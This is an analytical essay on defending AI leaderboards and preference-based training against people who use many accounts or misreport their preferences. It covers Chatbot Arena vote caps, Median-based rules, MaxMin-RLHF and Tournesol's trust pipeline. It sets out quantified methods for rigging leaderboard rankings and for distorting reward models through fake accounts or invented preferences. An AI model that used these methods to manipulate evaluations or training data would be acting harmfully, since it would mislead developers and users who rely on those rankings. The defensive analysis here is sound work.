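The cap in the formula applies over an account's lifetime. A daily cap of c comparisons would instead let an account supply up to c × D comparisons in D days. Under a daily cap of ten, a visitor who judges 100 pairs in one evening loses 90 of them, while someone who judges ten pairs a day for 100 days loses none. A daily cap therefore most affects people who judge many pairs on occasional visits, and someone who plans a long campaign can make up for it by spreading comparisons over more days.

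Zhao and colleagues report that in 2024 Chatbot Arena limited the number of votes per day from each IP address. This limit treats everyone on a shared network as one voter.

If each account may vote once on an item, a person with two accounts gets two votes. If the platform instead limits the total number of votes on an item, extra accounts can use up the available votes but can't add more. Arena's video leaderboards originally limited the total. Users voted on the chat service Discord, where several people could judge the same pair of clips. Arena revealed the models' names after two votes and ignored later ones, so one person with two accounts could have cast both. By March 2026 only the author of the prompt could vote, so a second account couldn't add a vote on that pair.

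Arena also limits how many votes it keeps for each of the most frequent prompts. The limit applies to all users together, so opening more accounts doesn't raise it. Under rules that Arena tightened in July 2025, it discards the votes over the limit, which are about 10% of all votes. Some of the discarded votes come from honest people who happen to send a common prompt, such as a greeting.

### 696 votes and 45,000 interactions

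In January 2025, Huang, Nasr and colleagues published *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, which estimates how many votes it would take to change the leaderboard. They added an attacker's votes to an offline copy of the voting record, which held about 1.7 million votes. They counted votes separately from interactions, which are all the prompts the attacker sends. Most interactions led to no vote because the target model was not in the pair.

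Moving the second-ranked model to first place took 696 votes and about 45,000 interactions. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127 votes and 206,000 interactions. At the bottom of the table, where models had fewer votes, moving a model from 129th place to 125th took 381 votes and 24,000 interactions.

These figures are out of date, and they describe a site without defences, whereas Chatbot Arena already had bot detection and rate limits. Huang and colleagues worked with its developers to add more. Their paper includes a statement from Chatbot Arena that it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard, though this doesn't prove that nobody had tried. In the discussion *Preventing cheating* on *3D Arena*, a similar site, dylanebert reported that some users were trying to skew votes against certain models, and that the site had excluded some users from the count.

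In a training set of 1.7 million votes, 696 votes would be only 0.04% of the data. They matter more on a leaderboard, where a small change in scores can reverse the order of two nearly tied models. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes an extreme case in which removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first, and no practical cap on votes per account could protect a result that close.

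Careless voters can also change a ranking. When Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the votes in a public Arena dataset with random ones, two of the three models they followed moved by five places. A cap limits careless and hostile accounts alike because it applies regardless of how they vote.

### Accounts times price

Huang and colleagues express the cost of an attack as

cost = ⌈N/C⌉ × price of an account + N × cost of an action + fixed cost

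N is the number of actions the attack needs, C is the number each account may take, and the brackets mean rounding up. The estimated fixed cost of preparation is 440 dollars. Without a cap, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so preparation makes up nearly the whole cost.

The number of accounts an attacker needs depends heavily on whether the platform caps votes or interactions. The table applies the formula to the move from second place to first. Its last column assumes that the attacker spreads the interactions over 30 days and that rankings otherwise stay stable during that time.

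| Cap per account | Accounts if the cap is on votes | Accounts if it is on interactions | Accounts if it is on interactions per day, over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 4,500 | 150 |
| 20 | 35 | 2,250 | 75 |
| 50 | 14 | 900 | 30 |
| 100 | 7 | 450 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 45 | 2 |

If an account costs $1, a lifetime cap of 50 votes adds $14 to the attacker's costs, while a lifetime cap of 50 interactions adds $900. A daily cap of 50 interactions adds only $30. The interaction figures may be too reassuring, however. In a later simulation, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that hundreds of new votes could be enough to improve a model's rank, even when counting every battle the attacker entered.

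Halving the cap and doubling the price of an account raise an attacker's costs by about the same amount. A lower cap also limits the most active honest users. A login requirement raises the price of an account for an attacker, while most honest users already have the e-mail address or phone number they need. It may still deter casual visitors. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, around 70% of votes were the first in their session, or about 1.4 votes per session, and some people may not want to register to cast so few. Huang and colleagues add that users may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous.

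An anomaly filter can partly replace a cap. Huang and colleagues measured their filters by how many malicious votes an account could cast before detection, and this number takes the place of C in the cost formula. Heavy users who vote in ordinary ways can continue without a limit. But the test would wrongly flag about 1% of honest users, and a tight cap would leave it fewer votes per account to examine.

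None of these measures stops an attacker who hires many real people to vote. Huang and colleagues consider a well-funded attack of this type almost impossible to prevent. A cap per account can't help, because each hired voter needs only one account.

### What honest users lose

Huang and colleagues want the cap to restrict honest users as little as possible, and suggest a simple strategy: set it at a quantile of honest users' activity, such as the median. A median cap can discard a large share of votes when contributions are uneven. On *3D Arena*, where the median user cast 8 votes and the mean was 15.2, a cap of 8 would discard at least 47% of all votes.

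Even a looser cap, at twice the mean number of votes per voter, would make Chatbot Arena discard many votes. In the sample in which the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes, that group would keep at most 2% of the original total, so the site would lose at least 20% of all votes.

The Anthropic data is even more uneven. If the 20 heaviest contributors supplied 80% of it, and workloads were equal within each group, each of the 20 supplied about 6,800 comparisons and each of the other 95 about 357. A cap at the median of 357 would keep about 41,000 comparisons and discard 76%. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the random error in the fit would roughly double.

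The comparisons that the cap discards would also have diluted the influence of anyone who splits their comparisons across accounts. Suppose one more person joins this pool with 1,694 comparisons, 1% of what the others supply. Without a cap, her share is 1.0%. A cap at the median, 357, lowers it to 0.9% if she uses one account but raises it to 4.0% if she uses five.

Developers lose less precision if they down-weight comparisons instead of discarding them. In the pool with the 1,000-comparison rater, a cap of 100 keeps 1,000 of the 1,900 comparisons and raises the random error by 38%. Weighting raters equally also cuts her share to 10%, but raises the error by only 31%. Down-weighting isn't possible with a rate limit at the point of voting, because the extra comparisons are never collected.

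Whether the added error matters depends on how much raters differ. If developers want to learn the average taste of a population, and the ten raters are a random sample from it, the 1,000-comparison rater's personal taste is itself a source of error. Let t be the variance of tastes across raters and s the variance of the noise in a single comparison. The expected squared error in the estimated average is then

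without a cap: 0.302t + s/1,900

with a cap of 100: 0.1t + s/1,000

The first term is t times the sum of the squared influence shares. The cap gives the better estimate when t exceeds about 0.2% of s, so even slight differences in taste justify discarding 900 comparisons, provided the prolific rater uses only one account. If all the raters apply the same guidelines and hardly differ, t is close to zero and the cap mainly wastes their work.

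## Taking the median rater or a random rater

A cap limits how many of an account's comparisons count, but a rater can still gain influence by exaggerating in the ones that do. To prevent this, developers can reduce each account to one estimate of what its holder wants and use the median estimate, or pick one account at random. Both rules can remove the incentive to lie, but a rater can still gain influence under either by opening more accounts.

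### The median of five raters

Suppose five raters' ideal levels of formality, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Each wants the model to come as close as possible to her own ideal. If the developers take the mean, the result is 0.5, and the last rater can raise it to 0.52 by claiming to want 1. On a scale without an upper limit, she could claim to want 2.9 and get exactly 0.9.

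The median is also 0.5, but the last rater can't raise it by lying. Any claim above 0.5 leaves the middle report where it is, and a claim below 0.5 can only lower the result. By the same argument, no other rater can benefit from lying. The argument holds whenever preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each rater has an ideal level and likes other levels less the further they are from it on either side.

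*Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) restates a 1980 theorem by Moulin that describes all rules of this type. If a rule for n raters is strategyproof, treats raters alike and never picks an outcome that everyone could improve on, it must take the median of the n reports and n − 1 fixed values that the designer chose in advance. For the ordinary median, half the fixed values lie at each end of the scale and cancel out. If all the fixed values lie at the bottom, the rule returns the lowest report. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) also lists this rule as strategyproof.

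Now suppose the last rater opens two more accounts and reports 0.9 from all three. There are seven reports, and the median is the fourth, 0.7. If she opens four more accounts instead of two, there are nine reports, and the median is the fifth, 0.9. She gets the result she wanted while reporting her true rating from every account.

If k accounts report the top of the scale, they move the median up by (k − 1)/2 places in the ranking of the other raters. In a pool of 10,000 raters spread evenly between 0 and 1, 51 accounts would raise the median by about 0.0025. They would raise the mean by about the same amount if nobody can report more than 1. The median gives better protection only if honest opinions cluster around the middle. If opinions are sparse there, one or two accounts can move the median a long way. A regularized median, which adds a pull towards a default value, limits such jumps.

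Nehama, Todo and Yokoo (2018), in *Manipulation-resistant facility location mechanisms for ZV-line graphs*, explain that classical voting theory paid little attention to extra ballots because most elections have an authority that can enforce one vote per person. Without such an authority, most of Moulin's rules fail, and only a strict subclass, the target rules, is also false-name-proof.

### How a false taste changes the model

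Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the median to language models, where raters care about many features at once. A rater's reward is again a weighted sum of a response's numerical features. Each rater judges a fixed set of n pairs and may answer according to any weights, even if they aren't her true ones. She wants the finished model to earn a high reward under her true weights, while the developers want the highest average reward across all k raters.

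They first show that existing methods are open to manipulation. One method maximizes a cautious estimate of the raters' total reward. Suppose one rater has weights (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). The model can give answer A, with features (½, ½), or answer B, with features (¾, 0). A is worth ½ to each rater, while B is worth ¾ to the first and nothing to the second, so the method picks A.

If the first rater answers as if her weights were (1, −1), A seems to be worth nothing to her. The apparent totals are now ½ for A and ¾ for B, so the method picks B. Her true reward rises from ½ to ¾, and the other rater's falls from ½ to zero.

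A rater who lies can harm others far more than she benefits. In a second example, one rater pretends to care strongly about a feature that nobody values. With suitable numbers, her reward rises from 0 to 0.01, while the true total reward for all raters falls from almost 1 to 0.01.

### The price of strategyproofness

Without further assumptions, any method that rules out such lies can perform very badly. Suppose each of ten raters has a favourite answer that is worth 1 to her and nothing to the others, and a compromise answer is worth 0.99 to everyone. Choosing the compromise gives a total reward of 9.9. Following one fixed rater, or one drawn at random, gives a total of 1.

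Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that every strategyproof method has a worst case like this, in which it achieves at most about 1/k of the best possible reward. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the loss remains even when the developers know everyone's reported weights exactly.

The proof turns each election into a training problem with one prompt, in which every candidate becomes a response with its own feature. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between at most two outcomes. The first kind ignores the compromise, and the second does badly when both outcomes are worthless to everyone. A later theorem by Gibbard shows that strategyproof rules that use chance must be mixtures of these two kinds.

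### A pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that a model can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. This is a strong assumption, since an answer can hardly become much shorter and more thorough at the same time.

Under their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, developers compute a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) of each rater's weights from her comparisons. They then draw a region around each estimate, large enough that it probably contains the weights behind the rater's answers. For each feature, they take the median of the raters' weights. Many medians are possible because each rater's weights could lie anywhere in her region, so the developers score each candidate model by the median under which it does worst and choose the model with the highest score.

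If the estimates were exact, only the sign of each median weight would matter. The best model would have as much humour as possible if the median weight on humour were positive, and as little as possible if it were negative. A rater who likes humour would gain nothing by lying, because if the median were positive she would already have what she wants, and if it were negative, reporting a larger positive weight would not change the median.

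Real estimates contain errors, and an error can give a weak preference the wrong sign. Lying can therefore still pay, but the gain is at most proportional to

√((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The constant depends on how well the rater's comparisons cover the features a model could vary. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves the bound. Raters may also exaggerate their true preferences to keep error from flipping the signs, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this doesn't weaken their guarantee on the model's quality.

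That guarantee limits how far the average reward falls short of the best possible:

shortfall ≤ c₁√(d log(k/δ) / k) + c₂k√((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

The first term covers the difference between median and average taste. The second covers errors in the estimates and grows with the number of raters, so the total shrinks only if each rater supplies many more comparisons as the pool grows.

The first term is too optimistic when raters' tastes are lopsided. Suppose 70% of raters slightly dislike humour, with a weight of −0.1, and 30% like it a lot, with a weight of 0.9. The average weight is 0.2, but the median is −0.1, and recruiting more raters from the same population won't close that gap. The proof assumes the median approaches the average for any thin-tailed distribution, but this requires an extra condition such as symmetry.

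### More accounts in the median

When the estimates are exact, the method amounts to a majority vote on the sign of each feature. Honest votes from extra accounts can reverse the result, as in Conitzer and Yokoo's example with two candidates.

Suppose six of ten raters dislike humour and four like it. If one of the four opens three more accounts, seven accounts like humour and six dislike it, so the model becomes as humorous as possible. The rater's extra accounts also vote on every other feature, so she wins wherever her side was at most two votes behind.

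She can do this by splitting her 100 comparisons into four accounts of 25. Smaller accounts have wider regions around their estimates, and a region that contains both signs can't help her side win. But she can make the sign clearer by always choosing the funnier answer, a kind of exaggeration the method tolerates. This is easier for one feature than for many, because 25 comparisons reveal little about dozens of preferences.

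In the running example, the median protects the other raters better than equal weights do. Nine raters don't care about length, so their exact weight on shortness is zero, and the median stays at zero when the tenth rater has five accounts. If she has ten accounts, she outnumbers the other nine, and the model always gives short answers.

### A lottery among raters

The developers could instead pick one rater at random and give the model the behaviour she wants. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this a random dictatorship and prove that it is strategyproof and unanimous. Unanimous means that raters who all want the same thing get it. It is strategyproof because a rater can't gain by misreporting: an honest report gives her the best model by her own standard if she is picked, and her report has no effect if she isn't. The proof requires the developers to fix in advance each rater's chance of being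 picked, so that it doesn't depend on what she reports.

When a rater is picked at random, opening more accounts changes a rater's chance of being picked, even if she reports her preferences truthfully. If every account is equally likely to be picked, the tenth rater's five accounts raise her chance from 10% to 35.7%, the same increase as under equal weights.

The developers can draw a new rater for each question, or train one model whose varied answers have the same expected effect, so that no single rater determines the whole model. Suppose nine raters want long answers and the tenth wants short ones. A single model matches the lottery if it gives short answers 10% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 2.20 points for long answers. If the tenth rater has five accounts in the draw, the lead falls to 0.59.

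Drawing a comparison instead of an account, and following the rater who made it, would be split-neutral, like the plain sum of losses.

A lottery can also be wasteful. Suppose a feature gives one rater 10 points and takes 1 point from each of the other nine. Including it gives the highest total, but the lottery leaves it out nine times in ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to the fraction of the possible welfare that a lottery can lose in such cases. The losses were limited in their four datasets of human choices because preferences didn't have this extreme pattern.

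### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, aim to protect minorities by maximizing the reward of whichever group does worst:

maximize over models: (lowest expected reward of any group) − β × (distance from the original model)

The second term keeps the language model from drifting too far, and β sets its strength. Because the developers usually don't know the groups, they choose how many to look for and let an algorithm find them. The algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts her choices, refits each reward model to its members' comparisons, and repeats both steps. At each later training step, the developers find the group with the lowest expected reward and update the language model in that group's favour.

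In a small experiment with film reviews, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Standard RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

A larger experiment used GPT-4 to simulate raters and to compare the trained models' answers with those of the original model. With ten times as many raters in one group as in the other, a single reward model predicted 42% of the minority's choices, worse than chance. The language model trained on it won 55.1% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 45.1% by the minority's. MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% and 60.0%. But its raters came from two equal groups, so a fairer comparison is with standard RLHF on equal groups, which won 56.0% and 52.0%. The test used only 50 prompts.

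### What a second account adds to a lie

Suppose first that each account counts as its own group. An identical copy then adds nothing, because repeating a number doesn't change the lowest number in a list. If nine raters want long answers and the tenth wants short ones, with equal stakes, the best compromise gives short answers half the time, even if the tenth rater opens four more accounts. Her split gain is one, but only because one account already gives her as much influence as the other nine raters together.

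But an invented preference can change the result. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with the same answers as before, A with features (½, ½) and B with features (¾, 0). The first rater has weights (1, 0) and the second has weights (½, ½).

| Reported weights | Reward from A | Reward from B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater, honest: (1, 0) | ½ | ¾ |
| Second rater, honest: (½, ½) | ½ | ⅜ |
| First rater, false: (1, −1) | 0 | ¾ |

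When both are honest, the lowest reward is ½ for A and ⅜ for B, so the developers choose A. If the first rater reports the false weights, the lowest reward from A falls to zero and the developers choose B. Her true return rises from ½ to ¾. (If the model may alternate between answers, it gives A three times in seven, and her return is 9/14, or about 0.64.)

If she keeps her honest account and reports the false weights from a second one, the developers still choose B and her return is ¾. A second honest account would have changed nothing. All of her gain comes from lying, which she can do with one account.

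This holds more generally when the model may mix its answers. The model the developers choose also maximizes a weighted average of the accounts' rewards in which only the accounts with the lowest reward have any weight. A rater with two false accounts among those with the lowest reward can replace them with one that reports their average, using the same relative weights, and the developers will still choose the same model.

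When an algorithm finds the groups, copies and extra accounts can matter again. Splitting a rater's comparisons across accounts has little effect by itself if all the accounts are assigned to the same group, because the algorithm fits that group's reward model to the pooled comparisons. But if she duplicates enough comparisons, the algorithm may give her taste its own group and merge two others. With several accounts, she can also join more than one group. She can use one account to express her real taste and another to imitate a different group closely enough to join it, then distort that group's reward model on the questions she cares about.

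### Copies and near-copies

*False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures* (Todo, Okada and Yokoo, 2019) describes rules that "ignore duplicate ballots". The result of such a rule depends on which preferences are reported, but not on how many accounts report each one. MaxMin-RLHF has this property when each account counts as its own group.

Immunity to identical copies is weaker than false-name-proofness, whose formal definition also covers lies. MaxMin-RLHF does not meet that definition because of the invented preference. Todo and colleagues cite a theorem that, for single-peaked preferences, any efficient false-name-proof rule has a counterpart that ignores duplicates and gives every participant a result she likes equally well.

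Deleting duplicate reports before calculating the median doesn't always stop a rater from gaining through extra accounts. In the example with five raters, extra accounts at 0.9 would then have no effect, and the last rater still couldn't gain by lying through one account. But if she reports 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 from three accounts, there are seven different reports and the median rises to 0.7. With real preference data, she might not have to invent the differences, because accounts that judge different pairs will rarely produce exactly the same estimate.

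## Averaging within raters and limiting unverified accounts: Tournesol

Developers can easily find repeated judgments within one account, though they can't always recognize duplicate reports from different accounts. The simplest remedy for repeats within an account is to average each account's judgments of an item, then average the results across accounts.

Suppose nine raters each give an answer a 2 on a five-point scale, and a tenth gives it a 5. The average is 2.3. If the tenth rater submits four more 5s from the same account, her own average is still 5 and the overall average is still 2.3. If she submits them from four new accounts instead, five of the 14 accounts give a 5 and the overall average rises to 3.07, the same as if the developers had simply averaged all 14 judgments. Averaging within raters therefore limits her influence only if she has no second account.

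### When the rule matches equal weighting

Averaging within raters gives the same result as weighting accounts equally over the whole dataset when every account judges every item, but not when some accounts judge more items than others. Under equal weighting, an account that judges 100 items spreads one unit of weight over all of them. With averaging within raters, the account has a full vote on each item, so its total influence grows with the number of different items it judges.

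A rater who judges 100 different items therefore gains nothing by splitting them among five accounts, since each item still gets one vote from her. She gains only when two or more of her accounts judge the same item. If she would have judged one item five times anyway, she can submit each judgment from a different account and raise her share of the vote on that item from 10% to 35.7% without extra work.

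The rules also differ in how much noise they leave in the average. Suppose two accounts judge the same item with equally noisy scores, and one has judged 10 items overall and the other 100. If each account has equal total weight over the dataset, the smaller account gets ten times the weight of the larger one on this item, and the variance of the weighted average is 83% of that of a single score. If each account gets one vote on the item, the variance is 50% of that of a single score.

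Averaging a rater's repeated judgments reduces the effect of her inconsistency, but not of her personal taste. Let t be the variance of tastes across raters and s the variance of the noise in one judgment. If one of ten raters judges an item five times and the others judge it once, the expected squared error in the estimated average taste is

averaging within raters first: 0.1t + 0.092s

averaging all 14 judgments: 0.173t + 0.071s

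Averaging within raters is more accurate when t is larger than about 0.28s. If raters differ less than that, counting each repeated judgment in full is more accurate.

### From repeated judgments to a public website

Tournesol, a website where anyone can join and compare YouTube videos, uses one opinion per user and limits accounts it can't verify. Its developers worry that recommendation algorithms learn from data that increasingly comes from fake accounts, and they describe their pipeline in *Tournesol* (2022). The pipeline, now called Solidago, assigns trust to users, turns trust into voting rights, fits a preference model to each user's comparisons, puts the users' scores on a common scale and combines them into one score per video.

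Tournesol produces video recommendations, and no language model is trained on them. But the same steps could be used to score a chatbot's answers, and those scores could be used to train a reward model.

The system was still in use in 2026. Tournesol's browser extension, last updated in May, shows the site's recommendations on YouTube's home page and prompts users to compare videos they have just watched. The documentation for Tournesol's *Solidago* software describes it as the toolbox the platform uses.

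### Trust from e-mail addresses and vouches

Solidago first gives some trust to users with a verified e-mail address at a domain the site trusts. This helps if one person can't easily get many addresses at that domain, as at most universities. An address from a free public provider is much weaker evidence that an account belongs to a separate person, because anyone can open several.

Trusted users can also vouch for others and pass on part of their trust. If they could give everyone full trust, one trusted user could vouch for a thousand accounts of her own, so the algorithm has to limit how much trust she can create.

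A simplified version shows how such a limit works. Suppose every account can pass on half of its trust, divided among the accounts it vouches for. A person with one fully trusted account vouches for several fake ones, which vouch for one another. The total trust of all her accounts is then at most

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

She can at most double her trust, however many accounts she opens. If accounts could pass on 80% of their trust, she could multiply hers by up to five. A higher fraction helps trust reach honest people who are several vouches away from a verified address, but it also gives more trust to fake accounts.

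### An allowance for unverified accounts

Counting only trusted users would leave most newcomers without a vote. Solidago therefore gives unverified accounts an allowance on each video, which they have to share:

total weight of untrusted accounts ≤ 2 + 0.1 × total trust of the users who rated the video

Suppose 20 fully trusted users have publicly rated a video. The allowance is 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 4. If five untrusted people have also rated it from one account each, each has a weight of 0.8. If one of the five instead rates the video from k accounts while the other four still use one each, her total weight is 4k/(k + 4).

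| Her accounts | Her total weight | Weight of each honest newcomer | Her share of all weight | Her share if all accounts counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 2.22 | 0.44 | 9.3% | 17.2% |
| 10 | 2.86 | 0.29 | 11.9% | 29.4% |
| 100 | 3.85 | 0.04 | 16.0% | 80.6% |

The allowance protects the trusted users well. With 100 accounts, she gets less than a sixth of the total weight, and more accounts would add almost nothing. If all accounts counted equally, those 100 would give her four fifths.

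The four honest newcomers' combined weight falls from 3.2 to 0.15, and the person with 100 accounts gains all the weight they lose. This happens even if half of her accounts rate the video high and half rate it low, so that their votes roughly cancel. A hundred honest newcomers who all arrived at once would reduce one another's weight in the same way, because the pipeline can't distinguish them from one person with 100 accounts.

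The allowance also limits the tenth rater in the running example. Suppose she is unverified, the other nine raters are fully trusted, and no account may have a weight above one. The allowance is then 2.9. With one account, she has a weight of 1 and a share of 10%. With three accounts, she uses the whole allowance and her share is 2.9/11.9, or 24.4%, a gain of 2.4. Adding more accounts doesn't increase her share, whereas a hundred accounts under equal weights would give her 91.7%.

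The protection is weakest for videos with few trusted raters. If only two fully trusted users have rated a video, untrusted accounts can have 2.2 of the 4.2 total weight, a slight majority. If none have, untrusted accounts have all the weight. As the number of trusted raters grows, the maximum share for untrusted accounts falls towards 9.1%.

A second trusted address adds far more voting power than another unverified account. It brings a full vote and doesn't use any of the allowance, so someone with addresses at both a university and a trusted employer may have two votes.

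### One set of scores per user

Solidago next fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each user's comparisons, which produces one score from each user for each video she has compared. For comparisons, this is the equivalent of averaging within raters, because a user who compares the same video 50 times makes her score for it more precise but still has only one.

The scores of different users aren't yet comparable, because users compare different videos and one user's scores may be more spread out than another's. Normalizing each user's scores in isolation can't solve this problem in general, so the pipeline has to scale users' scores against one another. Its method builds on Mehestan, an algorithm that Allouah and colleagues designed for votes in which each person scores only a few items.

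Mehestan first rescales each user's scores to run from 0 to 1. It then compares every two users who have scored the same two items, as long as each user gave the two items different scores. If Ben's scores for the items are twice as far apart as Anna's, that counts as a vote for doubling her scores. Anna's final scaling factor is an average of such votes from everyone comparable with her. The algorithm then decides in the same way how far to shift her scores up or down, using the items that she and others have both scored.

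Allouah and colleagues give an example with four items whose true scores are −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the users score only the first three, giving them −3, −2 and 0. The other half score only the last three, giving them 0, 4 and 6. Everyone agrees about the items, but the two groups use different scales and have only the second and third items in common.

After the first step, one group's scores are 0, ⅓ and 1, and the other's are 0, ⅔ and 1. The gap between the two shared items is ⅔ in both groups, so the scales already match. But the first group scores both shared items ⅓ higher than the second. Averaging the votes on level moves the first group down by ⅙ and the second up by ⅙. The four items then score −⅙, ⅙, ⅚ and 7⁄6. The gaps are ⅓, ⅔ and ⅓, in the same proportions as the true gaps of 1, 2 and 1.

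This corrects the error that unequal batches cause under z-scores, but it also lets users influence one another's scales. If Mehestan used a plain average, a user could submit scores that produced a very large scaling factor for other users, distorting their scores even for videos she had never seen.

### Lipschitz resilience

Allouah and colleagues want to limit how much one voter can change any item's score. They call a rule L-Lipschitz resilient if removing one voter's input never changes any score by more than L, whatever the voters report. F accounts can therefore move a score by at most F × L. If accounts have different weights, the limit is L times the total change in weight.

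The ordinary mean does not have this property for any L, because one voter can move it as far as she likes if the scale has no upper limit. Limiting reports to a fixed range would help when many people vote, but not when an item has only one voter.

The median doesn't have this property either. Suppose 1,000 voters report 0 and 1,000 report 5. Any number from 0 to 5 is a median, and Allouah and colleagues choose the one closest to zero. If one more voter reports 5, the median jumps from 0 to 5. The two groups can be any distance apart, so no fixed L limits the jump.

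Their solution is a regularized median, the value of z that minimizes

z² / (2L) + Σₙ wₙ |z − θₙ|

Here θₙ is voter n's score for the item and wₙ is her weight. Without the first term, the result would be the ordinary weighted median. The first term pulls the score z towards zero with a force that grows as z/L. Each voter pulls z towards her own score with force wₙ, however far away that score is. The result is the point where these forces balance.

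With L = 0.1, one voter of weight 1 can move an item that nobody else has scored only to 0.1, whether she reports 5 or 5,000, because the pull towards zero there is 0.1/0.1 = 1, which matches her weight. In the example with two groups of 1,000, the additional voter now raises the score from 0 to 0.1 instead of to 5.

On a video without trusted raters, the allowance of 2 limits all untrusted accounts together to a score of 0.2. On a video with trusted raters, extra accounts can have more effect than their own weight suggests, because they also reduce the weight of honest newcomers. In the example with 20 trusted users, the four honest newcomers would have a weight of 1 each if the fifth person had stayed away. Her 100 accounts add 3.85 to the total weight and take 3.85 from those four. Both changes can move the score in her favour, so the limit is 0.1 × 7.7, or 0.77, rather than the 0.38 that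 comes from counting only her accounts' weight. These limits leave out her effect on other users' scales.

Mehestan protects those scales with a related rule. It takes a regularized median of the N votes on a user's scaling factor, moves any vote more than LN/4 from that median to the nearest value within that range, and then averages the votes. The range is LN/2 wide and each vote has weight 1/N, so a voter's own vote can move the average by about L/2. The rest of the permitted L covers the voter's effect on the centre and width of the range. As more people vote, the range widens until it contains every honest vote, and the result becomes the ordinary mean. If all votes lie between −1 and 1 and L is 0.1, this takes at most 80 voters.

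### A quantile in place of the median

Tournesol uses L = 0.1 but replaces the median with a 20% quantile. Apart from the pull towards zero, a video's score is the level below which a fifth of the weight falls. A video that many users love but a sizeable minority dislikes therefore scores lower than one that nearly everybody finds fairly good.

This makes extra accounts more useful for lowering a score than for raising it. Suppose the person with 100 accounts gives a low score to a video that the honest newcomers and most of the 20 trusted users like. Her accounts have 16.0% of the weight. If one trusted user agrees with her, together they have 20.2%, enough to lower the plain 20% quantile to their low scores. With one account and 3.3% of the weight, she would need at least four trusted users to agree with her. To raise the score of a video that most people dislike, she and those who agree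 with her would need about 80% of the weight.

The pull towards zero reduces both effects, though it doesn't remove the difference between them.

### Thinly used accounts

Someone who opens 100 accounts probably won't make many comparisons with each. Solidago estimates how uncertain each user's score is and gives uncertain scores less influence on the result.

One simple way to do this is to replace the constant force with

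force = weight × d / √(d² + u²)

where d is the distance between the user's score and the current result, and u is the uncertainty. When u is small, the force is close to the user's full weight. When u is much larger than d, the force is only about d/u of that weight.

Suppose an account that has compared the video m times has an uncertainty u of 3/√m, d is 1, and every account has the same weight. A person who makes 100 comparisons from one account has an uncertainty of 0.3 and pulls with 96% of the account's weight. If she divides them evenly among ten accounts, each has an uncertainty of 0.95 and pulls with 73% of its weight. Together they pull with 7.3 times the weight of one account, which is 7.6 times her pull from a single account. With 100 accounts of one comparison each, each pulls with 32% of its weight, and their total pull is 33 times her pull from a single account.

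Uncertainty therefore reduces the gain from splitting work among accounts, compared with counting every account in full, but doesn't eliminate it. When u is much larger than d for all her accounts, dividing the work among k accounts multiplies the total force by about √k, as under square-root weighting. Only the allowance limits this gain, by capping the total weight before uncertainty reduces it further.

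### Tests with dishonest users

Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on artificial data with 150 voters and 300 items. Honest voters agreed on the true scores but expressed them on different scales, and each scored only some of the items. Half of the voters never scored the best fifth of the items, and the other half never scored the worst fifth. The researchers measured the correlation between each method's results and the true scores, averaged over 20 runs.

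The ordinary median failed to recover the true scores even without dishonest voters, because it doesn't correct for different scales. Rescaling each voter's scores to a range of 0 to 1 before taking the median also failed, however many items each voter scored. Mehestan recovered the true scores once voters had scored enough items. When voters scored very few, it did worse than the simpler rescaling, because too few pairs of voters had scored the same items.

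Malicious voters in the test all submitted the same random scores, as one person with many accounts might. Mehestan with L = 0.1 performed better against them than a version without a limit on influence, which did poorly. The limit reduced accuracy only slightly when all voters were honest.

In the test, each malicious voter scored all 300 items, while an honest one scored about 24. If 10% of the voters were malicious, they would therefore supply about 58% of all scores. The malicious scores were random, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who studies the algorithm and chooses the scores that distort other people's scales most. Allouah and colleagues also leave open whether voters would gain by misreporting.

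Mehestan alone has no trust scores and no allowance for unverified accounts, so the test doesn't show how well those steps would limit the influence of one person who uses hundreds of accounts on a single video.

### What the protection costs

The choice of trusted e-mail domains affects whose opinions count most. If most of the trusted domains belong to universities, academics will have more influence than electricians, however honest the electricians are. Vouching can correct this only for people who know someone already in the network. Everyone else shares the allowance for unverified accounts, so if 20 trusted users dislike a video and 1,000 unverified users like it, the dislikes will outweigh the likes by 20 to 4.

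The e-mail check also doesn't stop people from trading accounts, as happens with Outlier. Someone who borrows or buys five trusted accounts has five full votes, and neither the allowance nor the vouching limit applies to those accounts.

With a low L, many honest users must agree before a score reflects their opinion. Under an ordinary regularized median with L = 0.1, a video's score rises only to 2 when 20 fully trusted users all give it a 5. Reaching 5 takes 50 such users at L = 0.1, 500 at L = 0.01, and only five at L = 1. But at L = 1, each dishonest account could do ten times as much damage as at L = 0.1.

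The pull towards zero also favours well-known videos. If five trusted users all give an obscure video a 5, its score is 0.5. If 50 all give a popular video a 1, its score is 1, so it ranks higher even though its raters like it less. This would be a serious problem for language model preference data, where each answer often has only a few raters. With three raters and L = 0.1, no answer could score above 0.3.

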